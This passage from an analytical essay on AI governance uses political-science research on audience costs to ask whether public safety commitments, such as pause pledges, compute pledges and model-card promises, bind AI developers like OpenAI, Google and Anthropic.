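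Another objection is the delay. Sacks calls the proposed federal watchdog a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driver's licenses, and warns in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) that China will win while American models wait. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese developers at rarely more than six to twelve months. If a 90-day wait delayed each new generation of models by the full 90 days, one wait would use up half of a six-month lead. Amodei replies that the United States can hold China back in other ways, especially by restricting chips, and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This is plausible for one or two waits, but less so for a series of them unless the chip restrictions work or China agrees to wait too.

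Some critics think the proposals are too weak. Casar, for example, argues that slowing down isn't enough and wants an outright ban. A ban would be simpler to state than a waiting period, but officials would still have to decide when a model had become too powerful, probably using the same disputed tests.

Officials could also abuse the power to halt. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the video startup Argil, complains that Amodei devotes pages to controlling AI but none to controlling the officials who would have this power. Sacks predicts that a federal department would withhold approval until models suppressed what officials defined as "disinformation".

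The danger is real, but the June order shows that the government can already cut off a model without a published trigger or a detailed explanation. Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning before it had to switch its models off. Sacks defended the order the next day. A statute could limit officials to stated dangers and require them to give reasons. The Senate negotiators' plan would also let a company challenge a decision in federal court.

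## Does a public promise make backing down costly?

The legal penalties for breaking a safety framework are small, so nearly all the harm to a company that backs down has to come from how people react. Employees may leave, customers may switch, investors may sell and legislators may write stricter laws. Political scientists call such harms audience costs, and Fearon's theory of tied hands is based on them. Researchers have tried to measure them for leaders who threaten war, and the results suggest what an AI developer can expect.

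### Leaders who threaten war and back down

Audience costs are hard to observe because a leader who expects a heavy penalty for backing down will usually avoid making the threat. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments to avoid this problem. More than a thousand American adults read about a country that had sent its army into a neighboring one. In one version, the US president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders out by force and then did nothing. Tomz assigned the versions at random, so the difference in opinion measures the effect of the empty threat. It lowered support for the president by about 16 percentage points, and by more if the president had already escalated, for instance with a display of force. When respondents explained their disapproval, 72% objected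 that the president had said one thing and done another.

A good excuse can remove the penalty for backing down. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, repeated the experiment with 2,226 people recruited online. Approval was 51% for a president who promised to stay out and did, and 29% for one who made a threat and then did nothing. But when respondents also read that the president had received new information and that military experts agreed the country should not get involved, approval for backing down was 65%, higher than for the president who never made a threat. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports a similar result for named presidents. Both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats accepted this from Trump.

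AI developers nearly always have new information to cite, since the science changes every few months. But the survey presented the new information and the experts' agreement as facts. A company has to persuade people that its evidence is real, so its excuses may work less well. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, a replication of the experiment, also suggests that earlier research may have overstated how much inconsistency matters, or that it matters only in some periods and settings.

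None of this shows whether the penalty is large enough to change a decision. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz had shown that audience costs exist but had not compared them with the costs of going to war. A developer needs the same comparison. In the invented case of the 60-day halt, the penalty for backing down must be worth at least $700 million, and a fall in approval has no obvious dollar value.

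In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders rarely made threats they could not back out of. They warned of unspecified "grave consequences" or left open when and how they would respond. A leader who wanted to retreat could then argue that the threat had not covered this act, that some minor gesture had already fulfilled it, or that the real response would come later.

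Snyder and Borghard also found that the public cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched an earlier threat. They found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to fight. Defenders of the theory can reply that leaders avoid empty threats because they fear punishment, which would explain why punishments are so rare. But Snyder and Borghard think leaders avoid empty threats mainly because making them is bad policy. On either view, a clear ultimatum is good evidence that a leader intends to act, even if it does little to force them to.

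### Who would punish a company?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like Tomz's about an AI company, though it would be fairly easy to do. Researchers could tell all participants that a developer had continued training a dangerous model, tell half of them that it had earlier promised to stop, and then ask everyone whether they would buy from it, work for it or support regulating it.

Those questions would be more useful than one about approval. Voters can remove a president they disapprove of, but a customer who disapproves of a developer may keep paying because its model is still the best. Many customers and investors never wanted the halt. Like the publics that opposed fighting, they have little reason to punish the company for carrying on, and investors may be relieved. The penalty will come mostly from people who wanted the halt anyway, such as safety researchers, some legislators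 and part of the company's own staff.

Staff probably have the most power to hurt a developer that breaks its promise, because rivals are eager to hire them. Losing a few dozen senior researchers could hurt the developer more than a million people thinking less of it. But a long halt could also lower the value of staff's shares, which gives them a reason to forgive a developer that skips it.

### Checking the promises

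People can punish a breach only if somebody notices it. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

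The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple met 4. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting their model weights.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it got no credit, even though some secrecy about security is sensible. Other scores are too high because companies that made no audio or images automatically passed the indicators on watermarking them. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but any seller would have done that without a promise. The scores therefore can't show how far the commitments changed anyone's behavior. None of the eight commitments called for a halt, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence that a company would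 carry out a costly threat.

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 made a more specific promise. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from that summit, lists new or updated documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Anthropic, Naver and Cohere already had frameworks, so at least ten of the sixteen had published something by the deadline. xAI had published only a draft, and it released the revised version in August, after saying it would finish within three months.

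The deadline probably prompted much of the publishing, since several companies published in the same week. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), still had no full framework sixteen months later. The only consequence for either company seems to have been the loss of a few points in the index.

The index is the broadest regular audit of AI developers. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts, including Trager, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so one would expect it to be a demanding judge. The results for the companies that signed the Seoul commitments were these:

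| Company | White House indicators met | Framework by February 2025 | Index grade, overall | Index grade, frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | C | C+ |
| Google | 77% | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | No | D− | D− |
| xAI | Did not sign | Draft | F | D |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI still promises to halt at its Critical level. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report to suggest that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Yet these four companies also received the four highest overall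 grades, so a company can lose credit for weakening one promise and still look better than rivals that promised little.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised to give this work, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

The promise gave a number and a period but was still hard to check. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by that July. Its pledge would then have been 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If the company used 300 units in the following year, 5 units would be less than 2% of that year's use. Someone who remembered the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power would have expected 60. OpenAI didn't publish its total, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had kept the promise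 under either reading.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to giving it 20%.

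This time, breaking the promise had visible consequences. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, and in July five senators asked OpenAI whether it still planned to honor the pledge. Altman answered that the company would give at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". Those efforts include far more than research on controlling superhuman AI, so OpenAI could meet the new commitment partly with work it was already doing. The broken pledge was only one of Leike's complaints, and Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, so both might have left anyway. Investors did not seem to mind the broken pledge, and that October they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion.

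### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google had promised the White House that it would publish such reports for all significant new releases, and the Seoul commitments also required openness about testing. Google said the release was experimental. It published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a more detailed one on 28 April. Experts told TechCrunch that the first card was too sparse for anyone to check whether Google was keeping its promises.

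Whether Google broke a promise depends on what counts as a release. Anyone could use the model in March, so for most purposes it had been released. But neither commitment specified whether an experimental version counted or how soon the report had to appear, so Google could argue that it was on time.

In August, 60 British members of Parliament signed an open letter that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. It is not known to have lost customers or staff as a result. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate safety report that month. The criticism may have contributed, but European law had begun to require documentation in August, which is at least as good an explanation.

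### What dropping the pause cost Anthropic

Anthropic's commitment to pause was the best known of these promises, and the company drew harsh headlines when it removed the commitment on 24 February 2026. PC Gamer quoted Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Presidents in the experiments used this kind of excuse successfully, though Kaplan's concerned the competition rather than new evidence about the danger.

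It is difficult to measure how much backing down hurt Anthropic because the company was in a much more visible dispute at the same time. The Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of its models, and Anthropic refused over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost its contract, worth up to $200 million, as a result. Three days after the policy change, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. By the next day, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

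Anthropic clearly lost the government business because of the Pentagon dispute, since officials who wanted fewer restrictions had no reason to punish it for removing one. The refusal also explains the new users better than a change to a policy few of them had read. But their arrival would have hidden any loss of customers over the pause, so the download figures can't rule one out.

There is less evidence about how staff reacted. No wave of resignations over the change became public. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned with an open letter on 9 February, but that was fifteen days before the announcement. Some critics say people joined Anthropic because of the promise, though few have given specific cases. Employees may have found it easier to stay because the company was giving up money for a different principle that same week.

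Investors had a reason to welcome the change, and Anthropic still listed its shares in November. The change doesn't seem to have led to any hearing or bill in Congress, and the bills that would let officials order a halt apply to every large developer.

The Safety Index separates the two events better than sales or downloads do, because it grades military use and safety frameworks in different areas. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies were now planning to release systems even if it was "demonstrably unsafe to do so". But Anthropic still had the highest grade for its framework, and its overall grade was still C+, as it had been the previous winter. The reviewers may have thought that the new risk reports made up for the lost commitment.

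So no measurable loss is known, but that doesn't prove there was none. A loss of $700 million, enough to change the decision in the invented case, would be about 4% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, too little to detect when revenue is growing so fast. Some of the harm may also come later, if people give less weight to the company's next promise. Still, the Pentagon episode is awkward for anyone who relies on audience costs, because Anthropic lost a contract by keeping one set of limits but had no visible loss after dropping another.

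### When a promise is hardest to break

The Seoul deadline worked fairly well because everyone knew the date and could see whether a document existed. OpenAI's pledge had a number but no published total, and Google's had no date. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies report their progress after, for example, six months and explain what they did that they would not have done without the commitment.

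A company can drop even a clearly worded promise without being punished. Almost everyone noticed when Anthropic removed its promise to pause, but no group whose support it needed punished it. The audit by Wang and colleagues also found low scores for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, although a company that offers such rewards has every reason to advertise them. Wildeford argues that promises put a company's reputation at stake only as long as governments and the public are watching.

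That attention can fade, or the audience can lose its power. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon. By 2021 it had joined a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel, and it later fired employees who protested against the contract. In February 2025, as Wildeford recounts, Google dropped the promise, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Employees got the promise when Google feared losing them, but they could not make the company keep it seven years later.

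A developer that wants others to believe its promise could therefore make it to people who will still have power over the developer when the trigger occurs. A clause in a large customer's contract would be more believable than a blog post, because the customer could leave or demand a refund. If many companies keep the same promise, it may also eventually bind developers that never made it, because, as Wildeford notes, courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what others in its industry normally do.

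### Should every retreat bring a penalty?

Some defenders of flexible policies argue that harsh criticism of every revision leads companies to promise nothing. Suppose a public promise would earn a developer goodwill worth $100 million, but the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that new evidence will show the promise was a mistake. If backing down always costs $700 million, the expected cost is $210 million, so a sensible developer won't make the promise. If people are forgiving enough that an honest revision costs only $150 million, the expected cost falls to $45 million and the promise is worth making.

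But a company that merely wants to avoid a halt will also claim to have new evidence. If outsiders believe it, its retreat costs only $150 million too, far less than the $700 million it saves by carrying on. Leniency toward honest revisions therefore works only if outsiders can recognize them. A company could help by announcing changes several months ahead, exempting any model already close to the threshold from them, and letting an independent reviewer confirm the evidence. A retreat that met all these conditions would deserve a much smaller penalty than one that met none.

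Critics can add that a promise brings goodwill only because people expect it to be hard to break, so a company that wants the goodwill without risking anger if it backs down hasn't earned it. If the prospect of a penalty discourages developers from making promises they wouldn't keep, the developers that still make promises become easier to believe.

So far, the criticism hasn't stopped companies from making promises. Seven months after Anthropic dropped its commitment, it and five other companies signed the White House accord. But many of the newer promises are vague. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for the option of a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all three made the pause depend on many companies in several countries stopping at once, and didn't define what would trigger it, what would end it or who would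 judge. Like the leaders Snyder and Borghard studied, they left themselves so much flexibility that it would be hard to show they had backed down.
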